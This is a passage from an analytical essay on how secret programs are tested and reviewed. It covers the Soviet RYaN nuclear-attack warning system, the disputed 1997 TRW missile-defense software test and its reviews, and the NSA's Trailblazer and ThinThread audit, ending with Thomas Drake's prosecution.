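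The Americans may have added to the alarm. The FBI told the board that in some double-agent operations, US agencies had passed the Soviets material on military programs that could have suggested a planned first strike.

### How the KGB could have tested RYaN

Nobody had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power, so there were no true cases from which to calculate a miss rate. The invasion of 1941 was a poor substitute because the institute seems to have drawn its indicators partly from that attack. Testing them on it would have repeated the mistake of using the same cases for training and testing.

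The KGB could have measured the false alarm rate, because every ordinary month supplied a harmless case. It could have removed the dates from several years of old reports, including reports on past NATO exercises, and asked analysts which months looked like the eve of war. It could have counted blood drives in a normal year. It could also have asked one office to report without seeing the list, then compared its reports with those of an office that had it.

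The KGB could also have checked the model's main assumption against history. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and a large lead for years afterwards, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union. If the KGB had run the model on data from 1950, the Soviet score would probably have been below 40, and the model would have raised a false alarm.

Even a very good checklist would have been dangerous to act on. Suppose it caught 90 percent of real preparations and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of ordinary fortnights, and that a real attack was under way in one fortnight out of 10,000. About 111 out of 112 alarms would be false, by the formula used for the shipping containers. An alarm would occur roughly every four years.

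Nobody is known to have proposed any of these tests, although the closed Soviet files may contain such a proposal. The closest known discussion took place in August 1984, when Shapkin met with the Stasi. The head of East German foreign intelligence recorded the talks in Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*. Shapkin worried that the number of indicators could mislead the people watching them. He wanted to keep only indicators of steps that an attacker could not skip, and he said the list needed constant revision. He also warned that, in Soviet experience, computer projects might never be finished unless their designers first solved the problems of logic, software and compatibility.

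The KGB had also decided to stop sending field units the list and to send them only tasks derived from it, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language". This was a sensible precaution against units reporting what they thought headquarters wanted, and the secrecy could have improved the data. But it also limited the number of people who could criticize the list. The cover page of one Stasi copy, *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984), required a single department head to keep it personally.

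In 1986 East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported that it had covered 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 percent, "albeit in varying degrees". The figure measured how much of the list the service was watching, and it would have been the same if the list had no predictive value. The service also held yearly drills that simulated a surprise attack, which could show whether its officers were ready but not whether the indicators worked. Fischer found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or fully dealt with the risk of a false alarm. He also couldn't tell whether any particular number of matches would have triggered a warning.

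### Did Soviet leaders believe the warnings?

The strongest evidence that the Soviets were really afraid comes from November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in Eastern Europe suspended almost all flights except intelligence missions, put aircraft on 30-minute readiness and moved nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter. The advisory board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. Two Soviet statements listed by the History News Network also suggest real worry. In a *Pravda* article from November 1983, the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, acknowledged that the Soviets could not tell a NATO exercise from an attack. In a secret letter of September 1984, the new KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, called detecting a real nuclear threat the agency's most important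 task.

Some leaders sounded calmer in private. Andropov told the Stasi's chief in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, but added, "Maybe I am wrong." In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. Fischer admits that the stark tone of Gordievsky's cables had mesmerized him and other commentators, and he now favors a more balanced account.

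In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, the Spanish scholar Colom Piella (2024) argues that RYaN began in 1979 as research into using computers for intelligence analysis, did not start operating until 1984 and may never have worked fully. In the autumn of 1983, Kryuchkov was still telling the East Germans that the KGB had made no central decisions about it. Colom Piella concludes that RYaN could not have caused a panic during Able Archer.

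That seems right about the finished system, but an unfinished one could still produce alarming reports, and officers in London had been under orders since February to send them. But the best examples of the cycle, the blood-donor and Greenham Common reports, are from 1984, so they can't explain what Soviet forces did the previous November. The board did not know how far the model influenced the Politburo.

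Colom Piella also suspects that the model of Soviet and American strength was separate from RYaN's own computer, that Gordievsky confused the two, and that Washington then wrongly treated them as one. A separate origin is plausible, since the model was running two years before Andropov launched the operation. It is less clear that Gordievsky caused the confusion, because the board traced its information on the model to another source, whose identity is still redacted and whose reporting became available in the spring of 1987. The surviving East German files don't describe the computer system in detail, so the scores of 60, 45 and 40 depend mainly on the board's secret sources.

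Gordievsky is the main source for the doubts inside the London office and for how it found its material. Nobody has found the urgent telegram about an alert at American bases that he said reached London on November 8 or 9, 1983. He was probably wrong that RYaN began to wind down in mid-1984. The Stasi files show that the KGB created a new division for it that July and set aside 300 posts, and Fischer says Gordievsky had lost access to the cables by then. KGB annual reports for 1981 and 1982 do confirm his account of the new priority on warning of an attack, and an East German record of October 1983 confirms his account of the fortnightly reports.

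American analysts had trouble correcting their view of the Soviet war talk. In two national estimates in 1984, they dismissed it as propaganda. By 1988 the intelligence agencies had accepted the reporting on RYaN, but they put their new view in a tightly restricted annex not meant for policymakers. A more widely distributed estimate that December repeated the old doubts. The board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and estimate both its probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it.

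By early 1985 KGB officers no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously, but the monthly RYaN reports continued until at least April 1989. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), for September of that year, listed increased activity by NATO's leaders under the heading of signs of a sudden attack, although the leaders were discussing what to do after the elimination of intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, cancelled RYaN in 1991 and called it "a sort of window dressing". By his account, it had been reduced to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

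## Missile defense software and the 1997 flight test

In the 1990s the American defense contractor TRW wrote a program to pick out nuclear warheads in space. Nobody is known to have tested RYaN, but so many people reviewed TRW's program over the next decade that investigators began to examine the earlier reviews. The dispute over the program began in February 1996, when senior engineer Nira Schwartz told TRW that part of its software didn't work and that the company had to inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and she sued in April.

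Most of the public facts come from two overlapping reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Both are dated 2002 and have the main title *Missile Defense*. One dealt with Schwartz's allegations, and the other with those of Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had done his own analysis. Godfrey, who had access to the classified records, later examined one of the reviews for the Pentagon in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (2007).

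### How the software chose a target

The Pentagon wanted an interceptor that could destroy a warhead above the atmosphere by ramming it with a small craft called a kill vehicle. An attacker could release balloons and other decoys along with the warhead. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor detected each of these objects only as a point of light that varied over time.

The sensor recorded each object's infrared signal in two wave bands for tens of seconds. TRW's software reduced each signal to a few numbers, called features, and compared them with reference data, the values engineers expected for each object. TRW knew many of the objects' characteristics only roughly, so it simulated the flight 1,000 times to get an average and a spread for every feature of every object. The software used these averages and spreads to rank the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

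The public reports don't name the features, so take brightness as an invented example. Suppose the simulations put the warhead at 10 units, with a standard deviation of 1, and a balloon at 14, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are equally likely beforehand and N(x; m, s) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, then

P(warhead) = N(x; 10, 1) / [N(x; 10, 1) + N(x; 14, 2)].

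An object measured at 11 has a 79 percent chance of being the warhead. A second feature can separate the two further.

This method works only if someone knows in advance roughly what the enemy's warhead and decoys look like. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably differ in the infrared, but that engineers may not understand the differences or be able to predict them. The reference data are also a weak point in any test, because engineers who can revise the expected values after seeing the flight data could make almost anything match.

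### The flight

On June 24, 1997, a rocket carried a sensor built by Boeing, TRW's prime contractor, past a mock warhead and a group of decoys. GAO lists eight decoys (five balloons and three lightweight replicas), while Godfrey counts nine. One balloon only partly inflated. The sensor was not meant to hit anything. Officials called the flight an early experiment to find out whether the sensor worked in space. They decided only just before launch to use its data to test TRW's software as well.

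The sensor worked badly. An obstruction in the flow of coolant gas kept it 20 to 30 percent warmer than Boeing wanted, and its power supply produced electrical noise that looked like objects. False alarms were more than 200 times Boeing's limit. Boeing and the Pentagon office in charge of the contract knew before launch that the cooling and the power supply were faulty, and Boeing had already waived most of its own requirements for the sensor. This resembles the normalization that Vaughan described at NASA, although it is easier to defend in an experiment than in a crewed launch.

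Sensor experts whom GAO hired from Utah State University concluded that the extra warmth did not cripple the sensor but shortened its detection range by about 7 percent. They did not study how the warmth affected the software's choice of target, which depends on measuring brightness accurately. Godfrey reported that the sensor's sensitivity in one band varied by almost 10 percent over the range of temperatures. He thought that calibration on the ground had kept the error to about 10 percent, which he considered small enough for a meaningful comparison. Whether it was small enough depends on how close together the expected values were. In the brightness example, a reading 10 percent too high would move the object from 11 to 12.1 and cut the estimated chance that it was the warhead from 79 to 26 percent.

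The sensor collected signals for about 54 seconds, and TRW's main analysis used 17 seconds of that data. TRW had a reasonable explanation for leaving out the early part. The sensor's temperature was still fluctuating, which interrupted the signals and would have made the software drop its targets and start again.

The omission of the last few seconds is harder to explain. Schwartz alleged that the contractors left them out because the software had begun to choose a decoy. A later review team said TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the cut came several seconds before that. Boeing said the images had blurred as the sensor flew past. In April 1998 the contractors published results for a few of the missing seconds, in which one decoy rose in the ranking but the warhead stayed first. Godfrey later found about seven more usable seconds, with the same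 result. Some critics thought that as many as 11 were usable and that the decoy would eventually have ranked first. The public evidence mildly favors TRW on this point, but it comes from processed data and from expected values that TRW itself produced.

### What the contractors reported

Boeing and TRW disclosed the problems in stages:

| Date | What the contractors put in writing |
|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 | The software distinguished the warhead from the decoys |
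| August 22, 1997 | The sensor's performance was "excellent"; it also ran warm, was noisy and gave many false alarms |
| December 11, 1997 | The sensor detected objects less reliably than expected, its calibration in flight was inconsistent, and one decoy rose in the ranking |
| April 1, 1998 | The analysis had used about a third of the signals, with reference data cut to match, and a module for filling gaps in the signals had failed |

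The August 22 report called the test a "success" and praised the sensor in its summary, but described the problems in the body. Boeing told GAO that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data at those temperatures. GAO objected that nobody had defined words like "success", so readers could easily misunderstand them. It still concluded that the reports together gave the project office the information it needed. Officials there said the contractors had told them everything in late August 1997, but neither side could produce a record of the conversation.

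The project office did not report the problems to the rest of the Pentagon because, its deputy manager explained, his office was responsible for the contract. The office considered the faults normal for an early test and easy to correct. Meanwhile, directors of the missile defense organization described this flight and a similar one with a sensor from Boeing's rival, Raytheon, as proof that the system could tell warheads from decoys. One of them claimed in 2000 that the two flights had shown an ability "that went beyond the baseline threat". Godfrey judged such statements too broad for the data. The pattern fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, since the directors were more confident than the people who had seen the anomalies.

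The December briefing also described how TRW had altered the model that generated its reference data. With the new values, the mock warhead gained importance and came out as the target. The change may have been an honest correction, but it deserved an outside check. A Pentagon criminal investigator also noticed that the expected values had changed between TRW's successive analyses. TRW blamed one change on a scaling error, which Godfrey confirmed, and another on its faulty gap-filling module. Godfrey found the second explanation mostly plausible but said only a rerun of the simulations could have confirmed it.

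### Two reviews of the software

Schwartz had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Her original complaint concerned an add-on called the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, which TRW hoped would draw an extra feature from each signal. She later extended it to cover the main software and the flight test. The Justice Department, which had to decide whether to take over the suit, asked the Defense Criminal Investigative Service to investigate.

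The project office already paid a contractor, Nichols Research, to help it monitor the work. In November 1996 Nichols concluded that the filter was unlikely to improve the software, because it needed a lot of advance knowledge and was sensitive to noise. This partly supported Schwartz. But Nichols had built its own version of the filter from documents, because the project office was limiting contact with the companies competing for the contract. After Nichols talked to TRW's engineers in 1998 and corrected its version, the filter did well against simple threats. That result mattered less by then, because TRW had dropped the filter in October 1996, saying that the kill vehicle's computer was too small to run it.

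Nichols also installed TRW's main software on its own computer and ran it on 48 simulated attacks. The software met its requirement in 45 of them. But Nichols had given it perfect knowledge of what the objects would look like, and the simulated decoys were simpler than those in the 1997 flight. Nichols had planned to run the software on the real flight data too, but told GAO that it lacked the resources, although its engineers thought the job would take two weeks once they had all the information they needed.

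The lead criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective about a program it worked for. In 1998 the missile defense program office therefore turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group. Its director chose two scientists from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation. The program office asked them to finish within two months, using available data, but they took about eight.

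The team wrote its own version of the software's main functions and ran it on signals that Boeing and then TRW had already processed, rather than on the raw data. The signals covered the same third of the flight, and the team built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. It got essentially the same results as TRW. This was a useful check on TRW's arithmetic, but it could not have revealed a fault in the processing or the simulations. A team member told GAO that the approach was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data.

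In January 1999 the team reported that the software was "well designed" and worked properly, though it still needed some refinement or redesign. The team also called the software fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if the expected values didn't closely match what the sensor detected. The gap-filling module could do more harm than good, and only a few of the features that TRW had proposed were usable. The team predicted success in a coming intercept test if the targets deployed as expected. Nobody tested that prediction, because by then Boeing, which had become the lead contractor for the whole system, had chosen Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own.

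The report did not mention the sensor's cooling failure or its noisy power supply. The two Lincoln authors later said only about ten people were meant to read it, and those involved in the test already knew about these problems. Godfrey accepted this but thought the sensor's performance was too important to omit. He also called the favorable summary "overly generous".

### How independent was the team?

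The team's scientists worked for nonprofit research centers, each sponsored by the Air Force or the Department of Energy, that the government funds to give it objective advice. The program office relied on federal rules that barred the centers from having conflicts of interest. The team's director told GAO that his reviewers reported the technical truth whatever the program office wanted to hear, and the Lincoln authors told Godfrey that nobody had pressed them to reach a particular conclusion. Lincoln had also found large errors in the accuracy of Boeing's sensor in a separate analysis, so it could criticize the program.

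The missile defense organization created the advisory group, set the question and supplied the data. In 1998 its director wrote that the review's scope was narrow and that its purpose was "to provide confidence" to the program manager that the kill vehicle would perform as required. Officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the reviewers were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical. The officials said they would have included known critics as well as supporters. The program official who requested the review said he wanted people who already understood the problem and could work quickly. Outsiders would have needed more time, but the review took eight months instead of two, so much of the speed advantage of using insiders was lost.

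Schwartz's side had a similar weakness. The criminal investigators were lawyers who relied heavily on her for technical advice, although she stood to gain money if the suit succeeded. Godfrey recommended that such investigators get help from an expert with no stake in the outcome.

### The lawsuit

The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join the suit, relying mainly on the two technical reviews. An Army command had also advised that TRW's bills were not false claims, partly because this kind of research contract required only the company's "best efforts". So even if the software had failed completely, the government might not have had a case.

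A second Army office recommended that the Justice Department stay out of Schwartz's lawsuit, citing its conversations with the investigators and Schwartz's own wishes. But the lead investigator told GAO that his team had not recommended that, and Justice officials agreed that Schwartz had always wanted them to join. The Army lawyer on the case had read neither technical review. Fewer than one in ten such suits succeed when the department does not join.

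The lead investigator still believed TRW had misrepresented its software. His agency recommended a second panel to check the first team's report and study 11 papers by Schwartz and two other engineers. The head of the missile defense organization declined, saying the matter had been studied enough.

Schwartz continued alone. In January 2003 the Defense Department invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold information from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. A judge dismissed the suit the next month, partly because of the privilege. Two members of Congress had warned the attorney general against using it in this case. In *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), Congressman Howard Berman argued that GAO had discussed many of the same allegations in an unclassified report, so a court could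 have heard at least some of them safely. Schwartz had also sued Raytheon, and in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005) the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that suit because she hadn't shown that the parties could argue it without secret material. Neither dismissal settled whether her technical claims were right.

### MIT's blocked investigation

In May 2000 Postol wrote to the White House that the contractors had tampered with the flight data and that the simplest decoys could defeat the system. A year later he told MIT's president that the review team's report was fraudulent. Two members of the team worked for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so the university had to respond. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) describes how secrecy obstructed the university's response at almost every step.

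The provost took over because, MIT later explained, the vice president who normally supervised such cases was a Canadian citizen and could not get a security clearance. Postol was working from a draft of the report that a Pentagon investigator had redacted for Schwartz. The missile defense organization, by then renamed the Missile Defense Agency, decided that the investigator had no authority to release the draft and that it still contained secrets. The agency classified the redacted draft, although copies were already on the internet.

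An MIT professor with a security clearance completed a preliminary inquiry in late 2002. He did not find misconduct but listed six open questions, including why the team had ignored the sensor's problems and examined only part of the data. MIT then proposed a full investigation by outside experts with clearances. In May 2003 the agency refused to let them see the documents, saying that their work was not essential to a classified program and so they had no need to know. The agency could therefore prevent a review of its own disputed program by deciding who needed the evidence. It later classified MIT's inquiry report.

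The impasse lasted 33 months. In 2006 MIT agreed to let the Pentagon investigate. At MIT's insistence, the investigator, Brendan Godfrey of the Air Force, worked with an outside adviser, Norman Augustine. According to the university's student newspaper, The Tech (2007), Augustine had led the defense company Lockheed Martin and served on MIT's governing board. In January 2007, eight years after the report, Godfrey cleared its authors of misconduct. He criticized the Pentagon for the delay, during which memories had faded and one key participant had died. An article in The Tech (2008) argued that MIT had given up its duty to investigate independently.

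Secrecy also weakened the critics' arguments and hurt the people they accused. Postol insisted that the team could not have found a regular oscillation in the flight signals, because its graph showed no clear peak. But the investigator had removed the scales from the copy Postol saw. Godfrey's reviewers examined the full data and found the oscillation. The Lincoln authors could not use classified evidence to answer newspaper stories about them.

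### Did GAO answer the question?

The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported in March 2002 that GAO had found no fraud. TRW said the findings showed it had "acted properly". Berman, who had requested one of the reports, said the report had verified many of Schwartz's allegations. The FBI had also found no criminal fraud or cover-up, and called the question of whether the system could identify warheads a scientific dispute.

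GAO's conclusions were narrower than either TRW or Berman suggested. GAO did not rerun the software because it lacked the engineers and computers, and it said it "cannot attest" to TRW's claim. It also said that neither Nichols nor the Phase One team had proved or disproved the claim.

In late 2005 Subrata Ghoshroy, the technical adviser on both GAO reports, accused his own agency of suppressing evidence that the contractor had made false statements and manipulated data. Godfrey notes that GAO strongly denied this. Ghoshroy also said that Lincoln Laboratory had helped develop the ideas behind TRW's software, and that the laboratory's scientists therefore had a conflict of interest when they reviewed it.

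Ghoshroy's most serious complaint was that Berman had asked whether TRW had falsified or covered up test data, but GAO instead reported on whether the contractors had disclosed their key results and limitations. According to Ghoshroy, GAO's lawyers reasoned that a contractor that had told the government what it did could not be guilty of a false claim. He doubted that the undocumented conversations of August 1997 had ever taken place. He also said that the flight had cost $100 million and that two Nichols scientists had been willing to finish analyzing its raw data for no more than about $50,000, but the project office declined and GAO didn't hire them.

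Outsiders can't determine whether GAO suppressed anything, but its reports show that it answered a question about disclosure and relied on officials' memories for its finding of early disclosure. Disclosing every change to the data would not establish that the contractor was right about what its software could do.

### Why later tests used fewer decoys

The program had planned to use the same nine objects in its first two attempts to hit a mock warhead, but those tests, in October 1999 and January 2000, used only the mock warhead and one large balloon. So did a third test in July 2000. Postol alleged that officials had removed the decoys to hide the system's weakness.

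The official explanation starts with advice from an expert group called the Welch Panel. Several American programs had repeatedly failed to hit targets by direct collision, so the panel advised them to succeed against simple targets before adding decoys. This was sensible, because when an interceptor misses a target surrounded by eight decoys, it can be hard to tell whether the steering or the software was at fault. The panel wanted no decoys in the first tests, so the program manager's choice of one balloon made the test slightly harder than the panel had advised. Another official argued that the likely attackers, which the Pentagon called "nations of concern", could build only simple targets.

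GAO found that others inside the program disagreed. One high-ranking official objected that the system needed a more complete test. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle eventually flew, wanted to keep all nine objects. It was confident it could find the warhead among them and thought changing its software for a smaller set would add risk.

In a December 1997 study, Boeing and TRW recommended four objects. That same month, they told the project office about the decoy rising in their ranking. They pointed out that some decoys had not deployed properly in June and might behave unpredictably again. This was a fair concern about the test equipment, but an enemy's balloons might also fail to inflate, so it also exposed a weakness in software that needed to know what to expect.

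The simplified tests could show that the interceptor could hit a target, which the head of the missile defense organization told Congress was their main purpose. They were much weaker evidence that it could tell the warhead from a decoy. An interceptor choosing at random between a warhead and one balloon would pick the warhead half the time, compared with one time in nine with the original set of objects.

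## The NSA's Trailblazer and ThinThread programs

While reviewers were arguing over TRW's flight test, the National Security Agency (NSA) was choosing between two ways to sort digital communications. Mobile phones and the internet were producing far more traffic than its analysts could read. A small team inside the agency had built a prototype called ThinThread to pick out the useful traffic. The agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a much larger program that contractors would mostly build.

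Supporters of ThinThread took the dispute to the Defense Department's inspector general, who can audit the NSA because the agency belongs to the department. In response, the inspector general's office produced a Top Secret audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), and printed 50 copies. The public got a version in 2011, with most of the technical findings blacked out.

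### A prototype and a program

William Binney, an NSA mathematician, developed ThinThread with his colleagues Edward Loomis and Kirk Wiebe. By their account, the software examined messages as they arrived, used the pattern of who was contacting whom to decide what to keep, and discarded most of the rest. It also encrypted the details that identified Americans. An analyst could see that a suspect was in touch with someone in the United States, but needed a warrant to find out who. The developers put the cost of the prototype at about $3 million.

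Trailblazer began in fiscal year 2000. On March 24, 2000, the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, signed a charter for a new enterprise to exploit the global network. The agency planned to assemble the system in stages, largely from commercial technology, and have a first working version in fiscal year 2009. In 2002 it gave a group of companies led by Science Applications International Corporation a $280 million contract for a demonstration platform. In the New Yorker article *The Secret Sharer* (2011), Jane Mayer put the program's eventual cost at $1.2 billion. The released audit omits all cost figures.

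The two programs had different jobs, so these sums don't show which was the better value. ThinThread sorted traffic at a pilot site. Under Hayden's charter, Trailblazer's managers also had to retrain the agency and change how it dealt with the people who used its intelligence. A fair comparison would need either the cost of expanding ThinThread to the whole agency or the cost of the part of Trailblazer that did ThinThread's job, and neither figure is public.

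### What the complaint alleged and what the auditors found

Binney, Loomis and Wiebe retired from the NSA in October 2001. In September 2002 they complained to the Defense Department's fraud hotline together with Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA as a member of the House intelligence committee's staff. The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004 and limited themselves to the complaint. It made four allegations, three of which are partly blacked out:

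| Allegation | What the released audit shows |
|---|---|
| Trailblazer's development wasted a sum of money (amount blacked out) | The auditors said that "wasted" was the complaint's word and that they had not adopted it |
| The NSA disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs | The NSA called this inaccurate; the auditors rejected its objection, for reasons that are mostly blacked out |
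| The NSA modified or suppressed studies (rest blacked out) | The NSA disputed a passage that apparently concerned this; the auditors said they had documented support for it |
| The NSA did not do something (the rest is blacked out) | Nothing clear |

The public can't read what the auditors concluded about either program. News stories have often treated the audit as proof that the NSA wasted a great deal of money on Trailblazer, and the auditors may have thought so. The NSA told the auditors that they had found no evidence to support the complaint.

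Each blacked-out passage carries a code for its legal basis. In a 2016 letter releasing another copy, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General cited three grounds: classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal government deliberations. The most common code in the margins refers to a 1959 law that lets the NSA withhold facts about its organization and activities, even unclassified ones. For example, the auditors marked as unclassified the paragraph that lists the four allegations, but the amount of money in it is blacked out. A redaction therefore doesn't necessarily hide information that an enemy could use.

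### The earlier reviews

At least five groups had reviewed one or both programs before the audit began. The NSA ran its own technical review and a follow-up in 2001, and the audit also lists a technical review of ThinThread and recommendations by a "Tiger Team". Almost none of their conclusions remain in the released version of the audit.

The House intelligence committee ordered an outside study of Trailblazer's program office. The National Center for Applied Technology conducted it and reported in July 2001 that the program was poorly executed and overly expensive. The NSA's head of signals intelligence programs then asked the same team to take a second look. In December, the team noted that changes in management and in the plan for buying the system "promised to address" the problems. The text that follows the next words, "the study team found that", is redacted.

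The NSA deserves credit for inviting its critics back. Three years later, the agency also cited the study in its own defense when it argued that Trailblazer was meant to change its culture and processes as well as exploit digital networks. That is a reasonable point about the program's scope, but the broader scope made failure harder to define, because testers can count the messages a program misses but have no obvious standard for judging a change of culture.

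A September 2004 report by the NSA's inspector general, which Defense Department auditors summarized, criticized a Trailblazer support contract for improperly based cost increases and excessive labor rates for contractor staff. The report is stronger public evidence of waste than the hotline allegation, although it concerns one contract and gives no total.

### The March 2002 test of ThinThread

The developers have said that the NSA cancelled ThinThread in August 2001, three weeks before the September 11 attacks. But somebody at the agency was still considering the system the following spring. The audit reproduces part of an assessment from that time, when a test and evaluation team was examining ThinThread ahead of planned deployments. The team did preliminary work in February 2002, ran its formal evaluation from March 1 to March 18 and reported a week later.

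In their first finding, the testers saw no technical issues that would prevent ThinThread from going ahead, although the exact step is blacked out. They also found that its development procedures were effective and that work with the pilot site was going smoothly.

Most of the other findings concerned documentation, planning and user support. ThinThread had no user manual, no installation or maintenance guide and no detailed schedule. Users with a problem had to know someone on the team, because there was no list of contacts and no system for tracking complaints. One person maintained part of the system and made changes when users phoned or emailed. This worked with a handful of users, but the testers doubted it would work with many more. Some users found the team unresponsive, while others said it dealt with their requests quickly.

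The team classed the missing documents and the shortage of staff as serious risks to deployment, but thought an integrated team of developers and installers could overcome the lack of documents. These faults are common in good prototypes, and money could have fixed most of them.

More important for the dispute, ThinThread had no clear specifications and no method for validating its results. The testers concluded that there was "no way to determine if the system was successful or if it failed." They treated this as something to improve after deployment rather than as a reason to stop. That may have been sensible for a small pilot, but the most detailed public test of ThinThread therefore doesn't show how many important messages the system caught or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm. The developers' claim that it worked and the managers' claim that it didn't work well enough both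 rest on evidence that outsiders haven't seen.

The case only partly supports the idea that small secret teams can build useful things their managers would have refused to approve. ThinThread's team built a working prototype cheaply, but it did not produce the measurements that would have forced a skeptical manager to take the prototype seriously.

### Trailblazer's delayed assessment

Trailblazer had a more formal test plan. The NSA told the auditors that its Office of Corporate Assessments was checking the demonstration platform against 29 criteria, and that the Joint Interoperability Test Command, a Defense Department test organization, would run operational assessments. The results would go to the official responsible for approving Milestone B, when a defense program normally enters full development. The NSA described its assessment office as independent, but the office worked for the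 director who had chosen Trailblazer.

The auditors recommended that the NSA also appoint a team to make an outside assessment, and that the milestone official see the results before deciding. The released version of the audit does not show exactly what the team was to assess, and most of the recommendations on ThinThread are blacked out. The NSA rejected two of the audit's six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Hayden said that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach.

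In August 2004 the NSA said it was setting up the outside team and intended the team to finish its assessment in time for a December milestone. When the audit came out in December, the assessment had not begun, and technical problems with the demonstration platform had pushed the milestone to February 2005 at the earliest. By February an advisory panel had recommended "rebaselining" Trailblazer, which means replacing its cost, schedule and performance targets. The NSA moved the milestone to late in the fiscal year and said the assessment team would report by May 31.

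The delay gave the assessors time to do their work, as the auditors had wanted. It also fits the prediction that an organization would rather change its targets than stop a program. But the new targets are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA lowered them. Hayden told the Senate in 2005 that Trailblazer was several hundred million dollars over budget and years behind schedule. The agency abandoned the program in 2006.

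### Witnesses who feared reprisal

The auditors interviewed NSA employees and contractors, and wrote twice that many had asked to remain anonymous "for fear of management reprisal". The auditors often combined information from several sources in one paragraph to reinforce their conclusions. When the NSA challenged the passage that apparently concerned suppressed studies, the auditors replied that they had evidence but had promised their sources anonymity.

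Anonymity made the audit possible but weakened it as evidence. The NSA could not answer a witness whose identity and exact words it didn't know. Readers can't tell whether five witnesses saw the same thing or four of them heard it from the fifth. Some witnesses may also have favored ThinThread for professional reasons and liked being able to criticize Trailblazer anonymously.

Fear of reprisal is useful evidence about how the NSA evaluated its programs, though it doesn't prove that anyone suffered reprisal, and the auditors were not investigating that question. An employee who is afraid to be named in a confidential audit is unlikely to tell a manager in a meeting that a test went badly. Even a small chance of reprisal can keep cleared staff quiet, because an employee who loses a clearance can't do the job or easily get a similar one elsewhere.

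The staff had some reason to worry. In April 2000, a few weeks after signing Trailblazer's charter, Hayden complained in a message to employees that some of them had contradicted the agency's settled position in a meeting with congressional overseers, and said he could not tolerate this. A director may reasonably expect staff to carry out a decision they dislike, but Congress can't oversee a secret program if it hears only the program managers' position.

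### The prosecution of Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the auditors as a witness but did not sign the complaint. He later contacted Baltimore Sun reporter Siobhan Gorman, who wrote about Trailblazer and ThinThread in 2006. Drake has always said that he gave her only unclassified information.

By then the FBI was looking for the sources of a different story, the New York Times's December 2005 report that the NSA was monitoring communications involving Americans without warrants. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark, the four people who had signed the complaint about Trailblazer. They searched Drake's home in November. Prosecutors never charged the four signers.

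In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts that carried a total of up to 35 years in prison. Five counts under the Espionage Act accused him of unlawfully keeping national defense information. The others were for obstruction and false statements to the FBI. None charged him with giving classified information to a reporter. Drake's lawyers said he had kept some of the papers because of his work with the auditors and had not known they contained secrets.

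The case collapsed in June 2011, days before the trial. The judge had ruled that the prosecutors' unclassified substitutes for some of their evidence were inadequate. The prosecutors withdrew exhibits to avoid revealing an NSA technology, then dropped all ten counts. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge gave him a year's probation and 240 hours of community service, and sharply criticized the government for waiting more than two years after the search to charge him.

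The government had also overstated how secret at least one document was. J. William Leonard, who had run the office that oversees classification across the government, agreed to help the defense. He argued that one of the five documents in the espionage counts, an internal message praising a success, should never have been classified. The NSA declassified it after the indictment.

It is less clear whether the prosecution was revenge for the complaint. Investigators had an ordinary reason to question people who knew about NSA surveillance and had openly criticized the agency. But in *Bravehearts* (2016), the journalist Mark Hertsgaard reported that John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, accused colleagues there of giving the complainants' names to the Justice Department and improperly destroying audit records that might have helped Drake.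 Prosecutors had told the court that the office destroyed the records under its ordinary records policy. If Crane is right, the witnesses who asked for anonymity had good reason to do so.

Later reprisal figures are hard to interpret. Two issues of the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress*, each covering six months, list three completed reprisal investigations (2023) and six (2025). Investigators substantiated none of the nine. Managers may have behaved properly in every case, but reprisal may also be hard to prove, or employees who remember Drake may not complain in the first place.

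### Hayden's case against ThinThread

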